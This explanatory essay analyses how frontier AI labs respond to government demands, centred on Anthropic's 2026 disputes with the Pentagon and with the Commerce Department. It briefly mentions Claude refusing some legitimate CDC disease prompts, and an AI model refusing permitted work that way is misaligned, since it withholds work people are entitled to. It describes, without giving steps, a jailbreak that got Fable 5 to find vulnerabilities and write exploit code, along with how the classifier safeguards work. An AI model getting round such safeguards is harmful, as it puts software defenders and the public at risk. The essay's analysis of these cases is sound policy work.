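# When frontier AI labs should comply under protest and when they should resist government demands

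## What governments demand and how a lab can answer

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments buy from these labs and regulate them, and in both roles they make demands, which can be requests, contract terms, threats or orders to do something or stop doing it. A lab that thinks a demand is mistaken or dangerous can resist, or it can comply under protest, which means obeying while objecting and trying to have the demand changed. In 2026 the US government made two large demands of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Anthropic resisted one and complied with the other.

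The first dispute was about what the military may do with Claude. In the fall of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* that Congress writes the surveillance laws, the military obeys them, and no single company should add rules of its own. On February 26, 2026, a day before the Pentagon's deadline,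 Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds.

The second dispute began on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders. The Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model do what its makers have tried to prevent. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other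 testers had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow, but the company obeyed anyway. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

### Where the limits on a model sit

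Most people who use an AI model never have a copy of it. The model runs on computers operated by the lab or a cloud company, and users send requests to it from an app or through an API, which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Because the model stays on those computers, a lab can monitor traffic, block requests and cut off access, so Anthropic could carry out the June order on the day it arrived. Some users do not know which model they are using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warned that coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents might be using the suspended models in the background.

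Once Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or a contractor for use on classified military networks, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also cannot patch the model and has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. Government lawyers nonetheless warned in March that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude before or during a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The California court found that by August they had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had continuing access and relied on the broader claim that the government could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

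A lab's usage policy is the set of terms its customers agree to, and a term that limits what they may do with a model is a use restriction. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who sends input to its products, including people who reach Claude through another company's software. It forbids developing weapons and tracking people without their consent, among other things, and the penalties range from a warning to loss of access. Anthropic may write different terms for government customers where it judges the remaining protections adequate. The Pentagon had such terms, which by January 2026 already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

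A safeguard is a technical measure that stops the model from giving harmful help, regardless of what the user has promised. Some safeguards come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests. Others are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. When a classifier catches a request to Fable 5, such as one about hacking, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5, including its hacking ability, but with some of those classifiers lifted.

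Use restrictions and safeguards fail in different ways. A use restriction fails when a customer breaks the agreement and the lab can't catch it. A safeguard works even on dishonest users, but it can block legitimate requests because it can't detect their purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, even though its work gives it good reason to ask about disease. Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to get the model to answer.

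In the Pentagon's case, the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The California court called the military usage policy a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The public argument obscured this because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the two exceptions "safeguards" and Michael spoke of "guardrails". Giving up a contract clause is different from retraining a model to do something it now declines to do, and a lab could reasonably agree to one but not the other.

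### Kinds of demand

Some demands tighten the limits on a model, as the Fable 5 order did, so that fewer people may use it or it must refuse more often. Others, like the Pentagon's, loosen them. Obeying a dangerous demand to loosen limits is a worse mistake than obeying a needless order to tighten them, because the lab may not find out until the harm is done. A needless order to tighten deprives customers of a product until somebody corrects the error, which took less than three weeks in June.

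This is only a tendency. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws in critical software, and the government did not approve its return to a first set of US organizations until June 26. Keeping a limit can also do harm. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said Anthropic's restrictions could jeopardize military operations and put troops at risk, as quoted in Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

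Demands also differ by whether the government makes them as a customer or as a regulator. As a customer, it offers money on conditions that a lab can in principle refuse. The Pentagon was pressing four labs at once to accept "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). As a regulator, it uses legal power over a company whether or not it buys anything, as in the June order, which Greenberg Traurig described as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

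Investigators want evidence, such as a user's account details or stored conversations, or help getting it, such as a way into a locked system. A demand for records leaves the model's limits in place but affects its users' privacy. Investigators can ask for any records a company keeps. Anthropic, for example, keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks and misuse.

Officials sometimes make requests without invoking any power, usually for early access to unreleased models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government partners expanded pre-release access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. The company described this as partly a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but it announced the offer on the day the export controls ended, so an outsider cannot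 easily tell how voluntary it was.

An official who starts a dispute as a customer can later use the government's powers to press his demands. Hegseth began as a customer who wanted better terms. On February 24 he told Anthropic that if it did not agree, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Both threats went beyond what an ordinary buyer can do, and invoking the Act would have turned a contract offer into an order.

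### Ways of replying

The simplest response is to accept the demand. Google, OpenAI and xAI changed their terms to allow military use for "any lawful purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. Acceptance alone does not show whether a company agrees with the demand or just thinks it is not worth fighting.

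A lab that complies under protest does what it must, so at first the government may see no difference from ordinary compliance. But the lab also makes its objection known. When Anthropic complied with a government demand in June, it published its objection the same day, set out the evidence it had seen, and said it was working to restore access.

A lab can also ask a court to rule before it complies. Filing a lawsuit does not by itself suspend the government's action, so the lab usually needs a stay, a court order that suspends the action while judges decide whether it is legal. Judges may refuse to grant one. On March 11, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to stay one of the supply-chain exclusions against it. The court refused on April 8 and ruled for the government on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States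 Department of War*, so the exclusion applied throughout. A lab may also have hardly any time to wait for a judge, as with the June order, which took effect on receipt.

Refusing means declining what the government demands. A lab that refuses a contract term may still want the contract, as Anthropic did. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company strongly preferred to keep serving the military with the two restrictions in place.

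Finally, a lab can withdraw the product or leave the contract, so that the demand no longer applies. In 2018, Google pulled out of Project Maven, a military program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after an employee revolt, according to Breaking Defense's coverage of the Anthropic dispute. A lab can leave without cutting off service abruptly. After its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to switch suppliers.

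A lab can refuse a government by declining to sell to it or by disobeying an order, but the law treats these very differently. A contract requires both parties to agree. If a lab rejects the government's terms, the government normally buys elsewhere and the lab loses the money, which in Anthropic's case was an agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputed this. Amodei wrote that choosing contractors was the department's prerogative, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. An order, however, binds a company even if it never agreed to it. A lab that disobeys a valid order breaks the law and faces penalties, which it cannot escape by giving up a sale. If it believes the order is invalid and disobeys before a court has ruled that it is, it bears the risk of being wrong.

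The Pentagon dispute left open how far a government may go beyond taking its business elsewhere. The California court held in August that the sweeping measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, while the Washington court upheld an exclusion under a different statute.

### Three kinds of objection

A lab may think that a demand rests on a technical mistake, that it is unlawful, or that it is lawful but still wrong. Companies tend to combine these objections in public statements, though each needs different evidence and a different audience.

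Anthropic objected to the Fable 5 order mainly on technical grounds, arguing that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. It complained that the process was neither transparent nor fair, but it called the order a "legal directive" and did not claim that the government lacked the power to issue it. A lab can show that a jailbreak adds nothing new by running tests and sharing them with government specialists who can repeat them. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic supplied both the argument and the fix before the government lifted the controls, so it is unclear which of them persuaded the government.

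A lab that thinks a demand is unlawful should object in court, where the evidence is the text of the statute and the record of what officials did. When Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, Anthropic replied that the law he relied on covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, and promised to sue. The California court examined, among other things, whether the Pentagon had considered less intrusive measures, as the statute requires, and found none described in the record. How well Claude performs has little bearing on whether Hegseth's action was lawful.

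Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was of the third kind. He wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. He conceded that some of this may be legal, but said that was because the law had not caught up. A judge applying current law can do little with such an objection. A lab that raises it has to persuade legislators and the public, or a customer during negotiations, and the evidence it needs is evidence of how the practice would affect people.

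The Pentagon's answer is strongest here, because Michael argued that Congress, the president and the agencies should make new policy. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also pointed to Congress. Security Management quoted him as saying that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The disagreement is over who should decide while Congress has not acted.

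The objection to autonomous weapons is harder to classify. Amodei's stated reason was that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, a technical claim that test results could settle. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, while Michael asked how else to stop a hypersonic missile with 90 seconds' warning. Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but strengthen the one to surveillance, since a more capable model can assemble a fuller picture of a person from the same records.

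## Working out what legal force a demand has

On February 24, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two powers that have nearly opposite effects. A supply-chain designation stops the Pentagon from using Claude. Only an order under the Defense Production Act would have required Anthropic to do anything.

A lab that receives a demand has to work out which power the government is using, because that power determines the consequences of disobeying and whether a judge will hear the lab's objection before it must obey. The table lists the main US powers and one British one.

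| Demand | What refusing or disobeying can cost | Who hears an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed contract term | The contract | Nobody; the lab can simply decline |
| Informal request | No legal penalty, but perhaps a formal order later | Nobody; the lab can simply decline |
| Defense Production Act order | Fines, up to a year in prison, a court injunction | A federal district court; the order applies meanwhile unless a judge suspends it |
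| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense business; the lab has no order to disobey | A federal district court |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Government business; the lab has no order to disobey | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Is-informed letter | Fines up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, civil penalties | The Commerce Department; courts on narrow grounds |
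| All Writs Act order | Punishment for contempt of court | The court that issued it, then a higher court |
| Section 702 surveillance directive | Punishment for contempt, once a court orders compliance | A secret federal court |
| UK technical capability notice | A court injunction | The Home Secretary, who must consult a judge and technical experts |

### Contract terms and informal requests

A proposed contract term has no legal force until both sides sign. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9 told Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract within 180 days (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). The memorandum bound those officials but not the labs. If a lab has already signed and later withholds service to enforce a limit it gave up, it breaks the contract and the government can sue.

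Informal requests carry no penalty, but officials may hint at a power they could use. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, who observed that officials can sometimes get a result by having a power, without invoking it. Refusing a request can also lead to a formal order. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and used export controls after the company refused.

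The law limits informal pressure in some cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. The Stored Communications Act forbids communications providers from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages, except in situations such as emergencies. If courts apply that law to chatbots as they do to email, a lab that hands over conversations just because an official asked could be breaking the law.

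### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I, the part that lets the president compel companies, contains two kinds of power. Under a priority order, or rated order, a company must fill the government's order for something it already sells before other customers' orders. A lab that received one might have to serve the Pentagon's requests first. Under the broader power, the government can make a company accept a contract, and can allocate the company's materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary. Officials used allocation to ration aluminum and copper during the war but have barely used it since.

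A written rated order must state that it is "certified for national defense use" and that the recipient must follow the rules, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019). A company may reject the order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. The Commerce Department can override both exceptions, according to the rule text published by FEMA, the federal emergency agency. Companies have less room to refuse allocation orders. A company must generally accept every one it receives and may not charge the government more for complying, according to eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*.

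The president can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption to civilian buyers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats these findings as a condition for using Title I at all. It also describes a bill that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April.

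It is unclear whether the government can use the Act to make a company supply something it does not already produce. Some federal agencies think it can. Baker argues that Congress would have written such a power into the Act explicitly if it had intended one, and Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when agencies claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes.

Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. If the Pentagon ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its two use restrictions, the government could argue that it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Rozenshtein thinks that neither argument is certain to win, but that the broad wording on allocation somewhat favors the government. Anthropic would have a better case against an order to retrain Claude to stop declining certain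 requests, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. But the government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A retraining order would also raise the unsettled question of whether a lab's training choices are speech that the First Amendment protects.

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provision for Title I punishes a person who willfully disobeys an order with a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. General federal sentencing law allows a fine of up to $200,000 for an organization convicted of an offense of this grade, but even that would hardly matter to a frontier lab. The prison term is a more serious threat to the executives who decide whether to comply. The government can also ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply, and judges can punish disobedience as contempt.

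Under section 707 of the Act, a company is not liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A lab that had to break a promise to another customer to obey an order could rely on this protection. Rozenshtein expected that if Anthropic contested an order, it would comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can sometimes grant within days.

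Most of the Act's powers expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. A stopgap law moved the date from September 30 (Congressional Record, 2026). According to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a note by the law firm Haynes Boone on an earlier lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse, but they can arguably keep placing rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. A lab that receives an order after December 11 should check whether the power behind it is still in force.

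### Supply-chain exclusions

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk, and it used both against Anthropic. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it. Section 4713 covers similar acts by "any person", and its list includes extracting data. An American lab can plausibly argue that it is not an adversary under section 3252, but that argument would not help it under section 4713.

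Before excluding a supplier under either statute, an official must find in writing that national security requires the exclusion because it would reduce supply-chain risk, and that no milder step is reasonably available. For section 3252, the defense secretary must also consult procurement officials and notify congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress did not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier first. The US District Court for the Northern District of California suggested that this was presumably because Congress had hostile foreign companies in mind.

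Section 4713 gives suppliers notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes them. The head of the agency can postpone both if urgent national security interests require immediate action, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterward. A supplier then has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may review the exclusion, as that court explained in its September opinion in Anthropic's case. Challenges under section 3252 go to an ordinary district court because Congress created no special route for them. Anthropic therefore had to sue on both coasts over what was essentially one dispute.

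Neither statute requires the excluded company to do anything, but both put pressure on it through its customers. According to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), a law firm's guide, contractors covered by a section 4713 exclusion must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they use the supplier's products in their government work. They have three business days to report any use they find and ten to submit a plan to address it. Section 3252 is narrower. Government lawyers told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use the coding tool Claude Code under a general license to write software for a national security system.

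### Export-control letters

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was most likely an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on one company. The Commerce Department sends these letters under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. It has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters are private, and public restrictions often follow, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

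Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. If Commerce controls a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, a lab may need a license before it lets its foreign researchers work with them. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. It is less clear that a letter can stop foreigners from using a model that stays on American computers, since Rozenshtein doubts that remote use is an export.

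Violating the Export Control Reform Act is far riskier than violating the Defense Production Act. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil penalties without proving willfulness. The maximum for each violation is $374,474 (the statute's $300,000, adjusted for inflation as of 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A lab that kept a forbidden model online could commit many violations in a day. Commerce can also take away a company's export privileges.

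Congress also made these orders unusually hard to challenge. It exempted decisions under the Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people ask courts to overturn agency decisions as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but these arguments rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company over alleged forced labor. The appeals court in Washington refused an injunction because it found the company unlikely to prove that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

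The lab still has two options within the department. It can apply for a license, because the letter imposes a license requirement. It can also appeal to the under secretary in charge of export controls within 45 days, but it must obey the requirement in the meantime unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it.

### Court orders and secret directives

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers. A judge who has granted a search warrant can use the Act to make a third party help investigators. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, whether the order was unreasonably burdensome, and whether investigators needed the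 company's help. In 2016, the FBI relied on the Act to try to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone.

A judge signs an order under the All Writs Act, so a company that disobeys it can be held in contempt, and the judge chooses the penalties. But the company can ask the judge to withdraw the order and can appeal if that fails. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal basis under the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote that law specifically to compel companies, while the All Writs Act only fills gaps in a court's other powers.

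Recipients of surveillance demands usually have to keep them secret. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence can direct a communications provider to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad. The provider must help immediately and keep the operation secret. It can petition the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, and a judge has five days to decide whether the petition deserves full review. If the provider refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask the same court to compel it, and disobeying the court's order is contempt. Congress has to renew section 702 periodically, so a directive's legal force can also depend on its date.

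The FBI can also demand some customer records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and normally forbids the recipient to reveal it. The recipient may still consult a lawyer and challenge the letter in court. If the recipient asks for review of the secrecy requirement, the government has 30 days to seek a court order keeping it in place. A person who knowingly breaks that secrecy to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison. A lab bound by the secrecy requirement therefore cannot seek public support against the demand the way Anthropic did.

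Britain's technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a telecommunications operator to keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. It can include a duty to remove encryption that the operator applied. The Home Secretary issues the notice, and a judicial commissioner, who is a senior judge, must approve it. The law defines operators broadly enough that it might cover a lab running a chat service, even from abroad. The recipient may not disclose the notice without permission, but it can send the notice back for review and need not carry it out until the review ends. Amendments in 2024, however, forbid the recipient to make changes during the review that would reduce the help it can already give. The Home Secretary can seek a court injunction to enforce the notice.

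### When a lab can contest before obeying

An injunction is the most dangerous kind of order to disobey, even if it is wrong. In April 1963, Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a state judge's injunction. They believed the injunction was unconstitutional but had not asked a court to lift it. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions by five votes to four, without deciding whether the injunction was valid. People bound by an injunction must normally obey it until a court overturns it. The justices left room for exceptions where an injunction is transparently invalid or where the courts frustrate a prompt challenge, but a company would be reckless to count on either.

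Two years later the court reversed the conviction of one of the marchers, Fred Shuttlesworth, under the city's parade ordinance because it found that the city had applied the ordinance unconstitutionally. So a person can usually defend himself by proving that the law he broke was invalid, but that defense is usually not available to someone who broke an injunction.

Although an agency's order is not an injunction, a lab that disobeys one may be unable to dispute it later at trial. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to send all challenges to wartime price controls to a special court and to bar defendants from raising them in criminal cases. The lab's lawyers have to check what the particular statute allows.

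Sometimes the penalties are so heavy that a company cannot risk disobeying a demand to test whether it is lawful. *Ex parte Young* (1908) concerned a Minnesota law that cut railroad rates and punished violations with large fines and prison. No railroad could expect its employees to risk prison to create a test case. The Supreme Court held that Minnesota could not use penalties so severe that they frightened companies out of going to court, and it let a federal judge block enforcement while the case went ahead.

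In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), the court showed how limited this right is. A Wyoming mining company wanted a ruling before it obeyed federal rules about miners' representatives, and pointed out that it risked fines of up to $5,000 a day. The court refused because a commission and then an appeals court would review any fines before the company had to pay them.

A lab that received an is-informed letter could compare itself to the Minnesota railroads, because it would risk its employees' liberty and could not get ordinary judicial review. Commerce would answer that the lab could obey, apply for a license and appeal within the department. The lab's argument would be stronger if Commerce left the application unanswered while the model stayed offline.

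### What a stay requires

If the lab must obey while it sues, it can ask a court to suspend the order. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges ask how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others, and where the public interest lies. Judges treat the last two questions as one when the opponent is the government. They use a similar test, from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until they decide the case. A temporary restraining order is quicker to get but normally lasts no more than two weeks.

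Anthropic's failed request in April shows how much the balance of harms can matter. The appeals court said the case raised novel and difficult questions but did not rule on who was likely to win. *Two Courts, Two Postures* (Lee, Ramsden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges accepted Anthropic's evidence of cancelled contracts and departing customers, and counted those losses as irreparable because the company could not recover the money from the government later. But they gave more weight to the military's interest in choosing its own AI suppliers during a war.

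The judges were less persuaded by the claim that the exclusion had silenced Anthropic. They noted that the company had not shown any effect on its speech during the case, and cited Amodei's remark that it was "#2 in the App Store now!" A lab that plans to ask for a stay should keep dated evidence of every loss, and its executives should avoid boasting that the dispute is good for business.

### Questions to ask of any demand

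The lab should first ask whether the demand is in writing and who signed it. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic on social media on February 27. The signed letter that arrived on March 4 covered only certain Pentagon procurements, which was narrower than the ban on contractors Hegseth had posted. Lee and colleagues report that a government lawyer later told the California court that Hegseth's post had "absolutely no legal effect at all". A post can still do immediate harm, and federal agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The signature matters because Congress gives the powers behind such demands to particular officials, and a demand from anyone else may only be a request.

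The lab should find out what legal authority the demand cites. Anthropic said the June order cited national security authorities, but the government did not publish the order's legal basis, so outside lawyers had to guess at the statute. When the basis is unclear, a lab should ask for the exact provision in writing, since it determines the penalty for refusing and which court would hear a challenge. The lab should also check whether the provision authorizes what the agency is demanding. An agency that can require a license for exporting a model's weights cannot necessarily order the lab to retrain the model.

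The effective date determines what a lab has time to do before it must obey. The June letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and left no time to get a court ruling. The Pentagon's February deadline gave Anthropic three days to negotiate a term it was free to reject.

Finally, the lab needs to know who can review the demand and the deadline for seeking review. Under section 4713, a lab that spends more than 60 days negotiating may lose its only chance of judicial review. Anthropic filed suit in both courts on March 9, five days after Hegseth's letter arrived.

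## Obeying while contesting the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic took Hegseth to court in March, but it obeyed the June export order and negotiated. It switched off both models within five hours, said publicly that the government was wrong, and sent engineers to Washington to get the order lifted. The models were back in less than three weeks. But Anthropic made promises to the government in the process, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

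### From launch to shutdown

Officials already had doubts about how Anthropic controlled access to its Mythos models. Since April the company had been giving an earlier version to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program that helps defenders find flaws in their own software before attackers do. The administration approved 111 recipients. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Washington Post, says Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House said it first threatened export controls over this kind of access. A person close to Anthropic replied, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the company had cut off the telecom company without any such threat.

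Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. On Thursday, during a call about something else, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told White House officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was also responding to the administration's request for feedback on the model (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*).

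Senior officials met on Friday morning, June 12, and then tried to reach Amodei. At about 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down over a "national security threat" it did not describe, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amodei spoke with officials three times that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. On one call, Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out.

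At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, the company needed a license to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models worldwide because it could not tell foreign users from Americans.

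Anthropic therefore resisted a request before it complied with an order. The two sides disagree about how firmly it resisted. David Sacks said Amodei had refused to act, but a person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Someone familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

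Anthropic could hardly have trained a fix in 90 minutes, but it could have paused Fable 5, as it showed that evening. By pausing voluntarily, Anthropic might have kept the dispute out of export law, but it would also have conceded that a narrow jailbreak is reason enough to recall a model. Anthropic argued in its protest that this standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier lab.

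### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The dispute was over how much this mattered.

Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right about Kimi, the order could not have kept this ability away from China.

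Anthropic also distinguishes jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company called Amazon's finding minor and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

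Officials thought the finding was grave. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The White House had the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, look at Amazon's results, and an official told Cai and Haslett that they felt they had "proof". Officials were not troubled that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. One told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration.

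These positions are less contradictory than they seem. Anthropic tested what the bypass had produced, while officials feared what else it might produce from a model that, by the company's own account, can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. If a weaker model can reproduce Amazon's examples, those examples were easy, but the bypass might still work on harder ones. Testing that would mean trying the bypass on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test.

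The government may have had another reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group this was or how officials learned of it. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls, so if officials did have this suspicion, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

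Outsiders could check very little, because customers could not rerun Amazon's test on Fable 5 while the model was off and the government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She added that defenders need models that can do this kind of work. Moussouris is the best outside witness because she is an expert who read the report, but Anthropic chose her. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), but they did not need to have read the report to sign.

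The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, tried both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion, and strong safeguards can still have a serious weakness.

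### Whether Commerce had the power

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16. It was an is-informed letter, as lawyers had guessed. Lutnick relied on two provisions, and critics soon argued that neither justified his action.

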